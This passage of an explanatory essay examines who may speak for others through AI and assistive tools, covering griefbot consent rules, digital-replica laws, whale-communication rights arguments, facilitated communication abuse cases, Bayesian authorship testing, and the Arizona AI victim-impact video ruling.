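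The two researchers therefore recommend that both the donor and the person who will talk to the bot consent before it contacts anyone. They want companies to limit the services to adults, explain the risks beforehand, let people opt out, and retire bots respectfully, including automatically after long disuse. They would keep bots of the dead off social media, except those of historical public figures. They don't support a ban on recreating relatives without the dead person's consent, partly because companies would struggle to verify consent. They would instead have the service prompt the recipient with questions such as whether the donor ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered.

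Those prompts may make a careful daughter stop and think, but they are easy to click past, and a stranger who has a celebrity's interviews can lie in answering them. They are weakest in cases like the Qiao family's. The rules on opting out and retirement look more useful because a company can check that a living person has asked it to stop, without depending on anyone's honesty about the past.

### What the law covers

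The best-known American law on the subject, California's AB 1836 of 2024, mainly concerns entertainment. Anyone who puts a digital replica of a dead person's voice or likeness in a film or sound recording without the rights holder's consent can owe at least $10,000. The protection lasts for 70 years after death and covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death. There are exceptions for news, satire, documentaries and some other uses. A companion law, AB 2602, restricts contracts in which performers sign away the use of their replicas. New York added a law in December 2025 that requires consent from heirs or executors for commercial uses of a dead person's name, image or likeness.

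None of this would help the son who objects to his sister's chatbot. Their father was a private man whose voice had no market value, the bot writes text, and she isn't selling anything.

China's rules deal more directly with the technology. Regulations on synthetic media issued in 2022 require services that alter faces or voices to have their users get consent from the person concerned. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023 and on labelling in 2025. A dead person can't consent, but China's Civil Code allows a spouse, child or parent to sue over the misuse of a dead relative's name, likeness or reputation. Qiao's father was therefore in a better position than many parents elsewhere. He would still have had to find out who made the video, and lawsuits are slow, so others could have uploaded it again before a court ruled.

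In the European Union, the AI Act requires disclosure of some synthetic content. The General Data Protection Regulation gives living people rights to see and delete their personal data, but leaves data about the dead to national law. It could still give the son some leverage, because the father's emails say a lot about his children and the son could ask the company to delete what concerns him.

Shi and DiFranzo, writing in August 2026, found that none of the laws they reviewed started by considering the family, the company and the dead person together. One gap is that a company can label every sentence as synthetic without having to show that the dead person would have said any of it. A father's consent in 2024 doesn't settle whether the company may switch to a different language model in 2027. When two children disagree, the contract will usually favour the one who pays. For dead pets, there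 is no person whose consent the law could require.

### Whales in court

Some lawyers hope that AI will strengthen the legal position of living animals. Inside Climate News' *AI Is Decoding Whales' Communications* describes a paper by David Gruber and Gašper Beguš of Project CETI and two lawyers from New York University, César Rodríguez-Garavito and Ashley Otilia Nemeth. They argue that when science has revealed more about other beings' inner lives, the law has tended to follow, and that understanding sperm whales' communication could support at least two rights.

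The first is a right to be free from torture. Whales depend on sound, and noise from ships, sonar and seismic surveys drives them from feeding grounds and can deafen them. The team compares this with the deafening music that American officials played to detainees at Guantánamo Bay. Gruber says researchers once had to look for bloodied eardrums to show that noise hurt whales, but can now look for signs in the animals' voices. The second is a right to culture, since groups of sperm whales have their own dialects, routes and ways of finding food, which the young learn from their elders.

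Nobody has translated a single coda, but this argument doesn't require a translation. If whales' calls change consistently whenever a loud ship passes, a court could treat the change as evidence of distress without knowing what any call means. Recordings of humpback songs similarly helped sway public opinion in the 1970s, although the people who bought the record didn't know what the songs meant. The recordings helped start the Save the Whales movement, which led to the Marine Mammal Protection Act.

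An animal doesn't have to speak to have rights. Ecuador has recognised the rights of nature in its constitution since 2008. Its courts have heard cases on behalf of frogs, forests and rivers, and have sometimes required companies or the government to prove that a project won't do irreversible harm. The lawyers in these cases act openly as advocates and base their arguments on evidence about, for example, what a frog needs.

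Better evidence may not be enough where the law reserves a right for humans. In 2022, New York's highest court considered whether Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could challenge her confinement through habeas corpus. Nobody seriously doubted that elephants are intelligent and social, but the court ruled against her five to two because it held that habeas corpus protects human beings. Being able to translate elephant rumbles might not have changed the ruling. Tying rights to language is also risky, because an animal that suffers silently would have a weaker case than one that vocalizes often.

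### Who already speaks for nature

Some Indigenous campaigners object that AI might take over a role their peoples already hold. *Who Speaks for Nature?*, a campaign leaflet from Global Justice Ecology Project, says that Indigenous peoples have long spoken for the animals and places they hold sacred. In it, Adrienne Aakaluk Titus, an Iñupiaq member of the Indigenous Environmental Network, calls AI a threat to their "inherent right to speak for the whales". The leaflet warns specifically about carbon offsets, which let a company count protected forests or oceans against its own pollution. If software "translated" whales as agreeing to become offsets, a developer might present this as nature's consent and use it to override the people who live there.

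The leaflet is a polemic and cites no case of this happening. Its closest example is a campaign in which Hyundai attached sensors to trees it had planted and had a language model turn the readings into first-person messages. The sensors can detect dry soil, but the personality and the choice of subject come from the model and the company, which also plans to use forestry to offset its emissions. Researchers could use a noise test to check whether the messages depend on the sensors, but even if they do, that wouldn't give Hyundai any right to speak for a forest.

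The broader worry about displaced spokespeople is well founded, because it has happened without AI. Townsend and Lupin describe a United Nations forest-carbon programme, REDD+, which is supposed to consult local and Indigenous communities. In Uganda, the organisations running the consultation divided people into groups such as bricklayers and charcoal dealers, then invited representatives whom those groups had not appointed. The officials needed somebody to consult, so they chose people who were easy to invite, and translation software would be even easier to consult.

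But Indigenous opinion isn't uniform. Inside Climate News describes the rights-of-nature movement as Indigenous-led, and Māori leaders have called on the world to recognise whales as legal persons, which is close to what Gruber's team wants. Treating one leaflet as the Indigenous position would repeat the mistake Jay's colleagues made. Indigenous spokespeople, like biologists, may also be wrong about what a particular whale needs.

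Salkin's point about concessions partly answers the fear about offsets. Only an authorised representative can give something away on another's behalf, and whales have authorised nobody. Software might one day provide good evidence that whales avoid a noisy bay, but it could never provide their consent to a contract, and a court should reject any document presented as their agreement. The communities who live there can give or refuse their own consent, and no translation of a whale should replace it.

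### Four questions for any AI that speaks for someone

People who set up such a system should be able to answer four questions before it speaks to others. The table gives an example of adequate answers for the father's griefbot.

| Question | What the record should state | The father's griefbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Who agreed, to which uses, and who refused | His daughter, for her own use. He was never asked, and her brother objects |
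| From what sources? | What went in, whose it is, and which sentences go beyond it | 400 letters and emails, some about her brother. Invented sentences carry a mark |
| Who can contest it? | Who may object without an account, who decides, and what happens meanwhile | Any close relative. The bot stays out of family decisions until an aunt they both trust has heard them |
| Who can end it? | Who can pause, delete or inherit it, and what remains afterwards | His daughter, at any time. The original letters stay with the family |

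People can have a right to object without having a veto. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving anyone with a plausible claim a hearing, a reasoned decision and a remedy that fits the complaint. The brother might have his own messages removed while his sister keeps the rest. A company should preserve disputed material until somebody has decided the complaint, because deleting everything at the first objection would let one hostile relative destroy what another treasures.

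Who may make the AI speak depends on whom it speaks for. The woman in the care home should agree to it herself, independently of the device's operator, and should be able to withdraw her agreement in the same way. A patient may have agreed to a preference predictor while he was well. An infant's parent or guardian can authorise a cry analyser but can't treat its output as the infant's consent. No one authorised by a whale has agreed to anything, so people who use the software in court should present its output as their own evidence.

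## Deciding how much weight the words should carry

One afternoon, a woman's speech device in a care home plays two sentences: "Put some jazz on" and "My brother hits me". The same support worker helped with both, and nobody has tested whether the woman writes her own messages this way, so both are about equally likely to be hers. The staff should put the jazz on, because if she didn't ask for it, she will only hear music she may not like, and they can watch her face and turn it off. They can't treat the second sentence as her testimony on the same evidence, because if somebody else wrote it, an innocent man could go to prison.

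Listeners can mistakenly credit someone with words she did not author, or ignore words that she did. Believing every message or rejecting every message would rule out one of these mistakes, but most people have to accept some risk of both.

### Accusations that facilitators typed

Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist at a school in Maine, used facilitated communication with a 16-year-old girl who did not speak. Accusations of sexual abuse against the girl's parents and brother began to appear in the typed messages. *Facilitated Communication Persists Despite Scientific Criticism* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2012) quotes Boynton's account of how she tried to be careful. She says she compared the messages with the girl's behaviour, looked for spelling errors and turns of phrase that seemed to be the girl's own, and kept her pressure on the girl's arm light. She and her colleagues thought they would notice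 if they were influencing the typing.

None of these checks controlled what Boynton knew. Howard Shane tested the same girl for a court in 1992. After seeing his results, Boynton accepted that she had written the messages herself, gave up FC and became one of its best-known critics. Such a test takes little equipment, but nobody ran one until after the accusation.

Such accusations continued after the 1990s. *Critiques of Facilitated Communication*, an annotated reading list on a critics' website, includes 2025 reports about Kevin Plantan, who spent ten months in jail after FC messages accused him of abusing his nonspeaking autistic daughter. Prosecutors then dropped the charges. These accusations also harm the disabled person, who may lose her family because of a sentence she didn't write. If someone else is hurting her, investigators may be looking at the wrong person.

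Typed messages can also appear to give consent. Anna Stubblefield, an ethics professor at Rutgers University, trained in FC in 2008 and used it with a disabled man who did not speak. She began a sexual relationship with him, and his typed messages were her only evidence that he agreed. A jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault in 2015. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had excluded evidence about FC that she wanted to use, and in 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge instead of facing a second trial. The man could refuse in words only by typing with Stubblefield's help, so a typed "yes" could not protect him, and people who stand to gain from someone's consent should not help to type it.

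The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry adopted a policy in 1993 against using information from facilitated communication (FC) to confirm or deny allegations of abuse, or to make diagnosis or treatment decisions. In 1994 the American Psychological Association listed accusations of abuse among the uses of FC that threaten disabled people's rights. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association went further in 2018 and said that people should not regard FC messages as the disabled person's communication.

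Words typed by a helper can't be used to deny abuse any more than to confirm it, so "nobody has hurt me" is no reassurance. Disabled people suffer abuse more often than others, so staff who discount a typed accusation still have to look for injuries and changes in behaviour, and find a way to ask the person without the same helper.

### People whom others wrongly ignored

Martin Pistorius, a South African, fell ill at 12 and lost the ability to speak and control his movements. He became aware of his surroundings again in his teens, but for years his carers didn't realise it. One care worker suspected that he understood her and urged his parents to have him assessed. In 2001, specialists in communication aids asked him to look at particular pictures, and he did. He learned to use a speech device and later wrote a memoir.

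Other patients have been in his position. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published tests of people with severe brain injuries, including 241 who showed no visible response to commands. The researchers asked the patients to imagine actions such as opening and closing a hand, and recorded their brain activity. In 60 of the 241, about one in four, the activity followed the instructions, though a doctor at the bedside would have had no reason to think these patients understood anything.

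In 1984, the special education researcher Anne Donnellan proposed that when the evidence is inconclusive, teachers should make the assumption that will do the least harm if it is wrong. Under this rule, a school that is unsure whether a girl can learn to read should teach her. It will waste some lessons if she can't learn, but if it wrongly assumes she can't, it will never teach her, and her illiteracy will seem to confirm the assumption. Many advocates call this presuming competence.

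The rule becomes contentious when people apply it to messages. Heyworth, Chan and Lawson argued in 2022 for presuming that autistic people are competent communicators and for a more favourable view of FC. Katharine Beals replied the same year in an article with the words "we should not presume competence" in its title. Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different decisions. Donnellan's reasoning supports speaking to the woman in the care home as an adult, teaching her and finding her a better device. It doesn't show that she wrote a particular sentence, and the FC cases show that assuming she did can be the more dangerous choice. Presuming that she has something to say is also a good reason to test the device, because otherwise people may mistake someone else's words for hers.

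Rom Houben, a Belgian man, was wrongly thought to be unconscious and later wrongly credited with words that were not his. For more than 20 years after a car crash, doctors believed he was in a vegetative state. The neurologist Steven Laureys then found that he was conscious, and in 2009 reporters published moving statements that Houben had supposedly typed with a facilitator holding his hand. Laureys later showed him objects while the facilitator was out of the room, and the typed answers were wrong.

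### What a test result should do to a belief

Even a rough number can help here. Suppose that before any test there is a 10% chance that the messages the woman types with her support worker are her own. The examiners have a test that 80% of genuine authors would pass and 5% of other people would pass by luck. These figures are illustrative, but close to those for the 20-trial picture test described earlier.

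Imagine 1,000 people in her position. Of the 100 who write their own messages, 80 pass. Of the 900 who don't, 45 pass. So 125 people pass, and 80 of them are genuine authors:

P(author | pass) = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%.

Among the 875 who fail, 20 are genuine authors:

P(author | fail) = (0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%.

A pass leaves her authorship less certain than many people would expect. Only one non-author in 20 passes, but non-authors outnumber authors nine to one at the start, so they account for more than a third of all passes.

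| Chance before the test | After a failure | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 14% | 72% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 64% | 97% |
| 50% | 17% | 94% | 99.6% |

The starting figure should come from the method's record. For traditional FC, 1% would be generous. Someone who types with nobody nearby needs no test. If two people started from 1% and 50% for letter boards, they would be much closer together after two passes. The last column assumes that the two results are independent, which they wouldn't be if the helper could see the pictures reflected in the same window both times.

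Whether 64% is enough depends on what the staff would do with the message. Let *p* be the chance that the words are hers, *F* the harm done by acting on them if they aren't, and *M* the harm done by ignoring them if they are. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and ignoring has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

| Decision | *F* | *M* | Act above | After a failure (2.3%) | Untested (10%) | After a pass (64%) |
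|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the music requested | 1 | 19 | 5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancel a planned move | 1 | 1 | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| Use an accusation as her testimony | 99 | 1 | 99% | No | No | No |

How bad each mistake would be is a moral judgement, and doing the arithmetic only makes people state it. Somebody might object to the last row because ignoring a true accusation could leave her with a man who hits her. That would be terrible, but the staff have more choices than prosecuting the brother or forgetting the message. They can make sure someone else is in the room when he visits, ask a doctor to examine her and arrange another test. If the accusation is false, these steps do much less harm than a wrongful conviction, so they are justified at a much lower probability that it is true. Similarly, postponing the move for two weeks needs less evidence than cancelling it.

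A court would also want to know whether the accusation is true. Even if it is hers, she could be mistaken, as any witness could. Passing a picture test doesn't show that every word of a long statement is hers, so 64% is too high a figure for the details.

### An AI likeness addresses a judge

In the best-known case of an AI speaking in court for a dead person, almost everyone knew who had written the words. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) reports that nearly 50 people sent written statements for the sentencing on 1 May 2025 and ten people spoke. The family then played a video in which Pelkey's likeness addressed the court in a copy of his voice. According to OPB's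 *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), the likeness first said it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI".

Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the script, in which the likeness told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The family wanted the maximum sentence, so she was not simply writing her own plea. Law Society of Ireland's *AI delivers victim-impact statement in US* quotes her as saying that her brother "said things that would never come out of my mouth". Her knowledge of him may well have made the script accurate. But her feeling that he was speaking can't show that it was, because the FC facilitators also sincerely felt that the words came from someone else. A statement that Pelkey wrote before he died, which his brother read to the court, was better evidence. Prosecutors later argued that the script was consistent with it.

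Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and described it as Pelkey's. But News-Press NOW reported that he also said the family had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". In the same remarks, he treated the message as both the dead man's view and the family's idea of it. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available and more than prosecutors had requested.

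Horcasitas appealed, arguing that the lifelike video unfairly influenced the judge. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from other videos families show at sentencings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence.

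Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges' main reason, which was that the video removed the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed Pelkey would have said and his own voice. The likeness had called itself "a true representation" of him, and the judges wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error". Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, notes that the judges did not object to the genuine footage of Pelkey in the same video.

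Even a message of forgiveness could have been unfair to the man it forgave. The appeal judges admitted that they couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, only that it had played a part. Seeing Pelkey alive and generous may have made his death seem a greater loss. Even if Lang would have imposed the same term without the video, he relied on words that were presented as Pelkey's but that Pelkey never said.

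In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said that she had meant to sway the judge and that families should have every opportunity to convey who a dead person was. She compared the ruling with the years that American courts took to accept photographs. But a photograph records something that happened, which weakens the comparison. The appeal judges drew the same distinction when they contrasted the video with pictures of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which an earlier court had narrowly allowed.

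As of early October, the new hearing had no date. Wales is prepared to read the same script aloud to the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she told Gault. "The delivery method will." The change matters because Lang will see a sister giving her view of her brother and can weigh it as such.

The ruling is the first published Arizona decision on an AI depiction of a victim at sentencing, and it doesn't bind courts in other states. A draft rule for the US federal courts, published in August 2025, would require some machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The rule would have had little effect in this case, since the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply at sentencing and a person wrote the script.

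### Messages that people don't want to hear

The judge welcomed what the likeness said, and most people would have too. A family may just as readily accept "I'd love to move" from an untested device, then ask for 40 trials with hidden pictures when it produces "I want to stay here". If they would do the same thing whichever sentence appeared, they aren't using the device to decide. They can guard against this by writing down, before they ask her, what they would do after each answer and how much evidence they would need. They can reasonably require more evidence for one answer than the other only if wrongly accepting that answer would do more harm.

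With animals, there is often better evidence for a refusal than for any translation. A zoo could give an elephant a lever that closes the shutters between her and the visitors. If she used it every morning, her keepers would know that she preferred the shutters closed at that time of day, without having to interpret her rumbles.

Suppose a collar on a pig at a slaughterhouse displayed "I am afraid". The display would add very little to what the pig's screams and struggles already show. Someone moved by the collar but not by the screams would be responding to the English, nearly all of which comes from the developer. People who expect translation to change how we treat animals may be right about its emotional effect, but farmers, zoos and pet owners already see plenty of refusals from animals and often have a financial reason not to act on them.

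Taking a refusal seriously doesn't always mean obeying it. A dog that backs away from a needle has made his preference clear, and his owner may still be right to hold him for the vaccination. She should admit that she is overruling him. An app that translated his whimper as "I'm being brave!" would hide that from her.

### Wording that matches the evidence

Most of the harm in these cases began when someone wrote "she says" without evidence that the words were hers, though a more exact attribution would have taken only a few more words.

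| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| She types alone, or can reject a wrong sentence by an independent route | "She says she wants to stay." |
| She picked some words and software built the sentence, but she may not be able to check it | "She chose 'stay' and 'home'. Her device wrote the rest." |
| She needs a helper and has passed a message-passing test with that helper | "She typed this with her support worker's help. In tests, she could pass on information the worker didn't have." |
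| She needs a helper and nobody has tested them | "A message typed with her support worker's help reads 'I want to stay here'. We don't know who wrote it." |
| Software predicted a patient's choice | "The software estimates a 72% chance that he would have declined CPR. He has not been asked." |
| An app classified a cry | "The app labelled the cry 'hungry'. He stopped crying when we fed him." |
| An animal chose between two options | "The dog stayed inside when we opened the door." |
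| A dead man left a relevant letter | "He wrote in 1994 that he wanted to stay near his parents." |
| A chatbot generated an answer from his letters | "A chatbot that his daughter built produced this. We found no letter in which he said it." |
| Relatives are relying on what they know of her | "Her family believes she would say that she wants to stay." |
| Someone is arguing for her interests | "Her doctor thinks she would be better off staying." |

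The attribution should be in the same sentence as the claim. The Pelkey video opened with a disclosure but used "I" for the rest of the speech, and the judge responded as if Pelkey had spoken. A separate disclosure also tends to get lost when people copy notes. A third-person sentence is more likely to keep its attribution when copied, but some mourners in the griefbot study by Manning and colleagues still called the third-person version "grandma".

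Too much caution is also a mistake. If a man types every word of a complaint to his bank, the clerk should record that he complained. Recording that "a device stated" he was unhappy wrongly attributes his words to the device.
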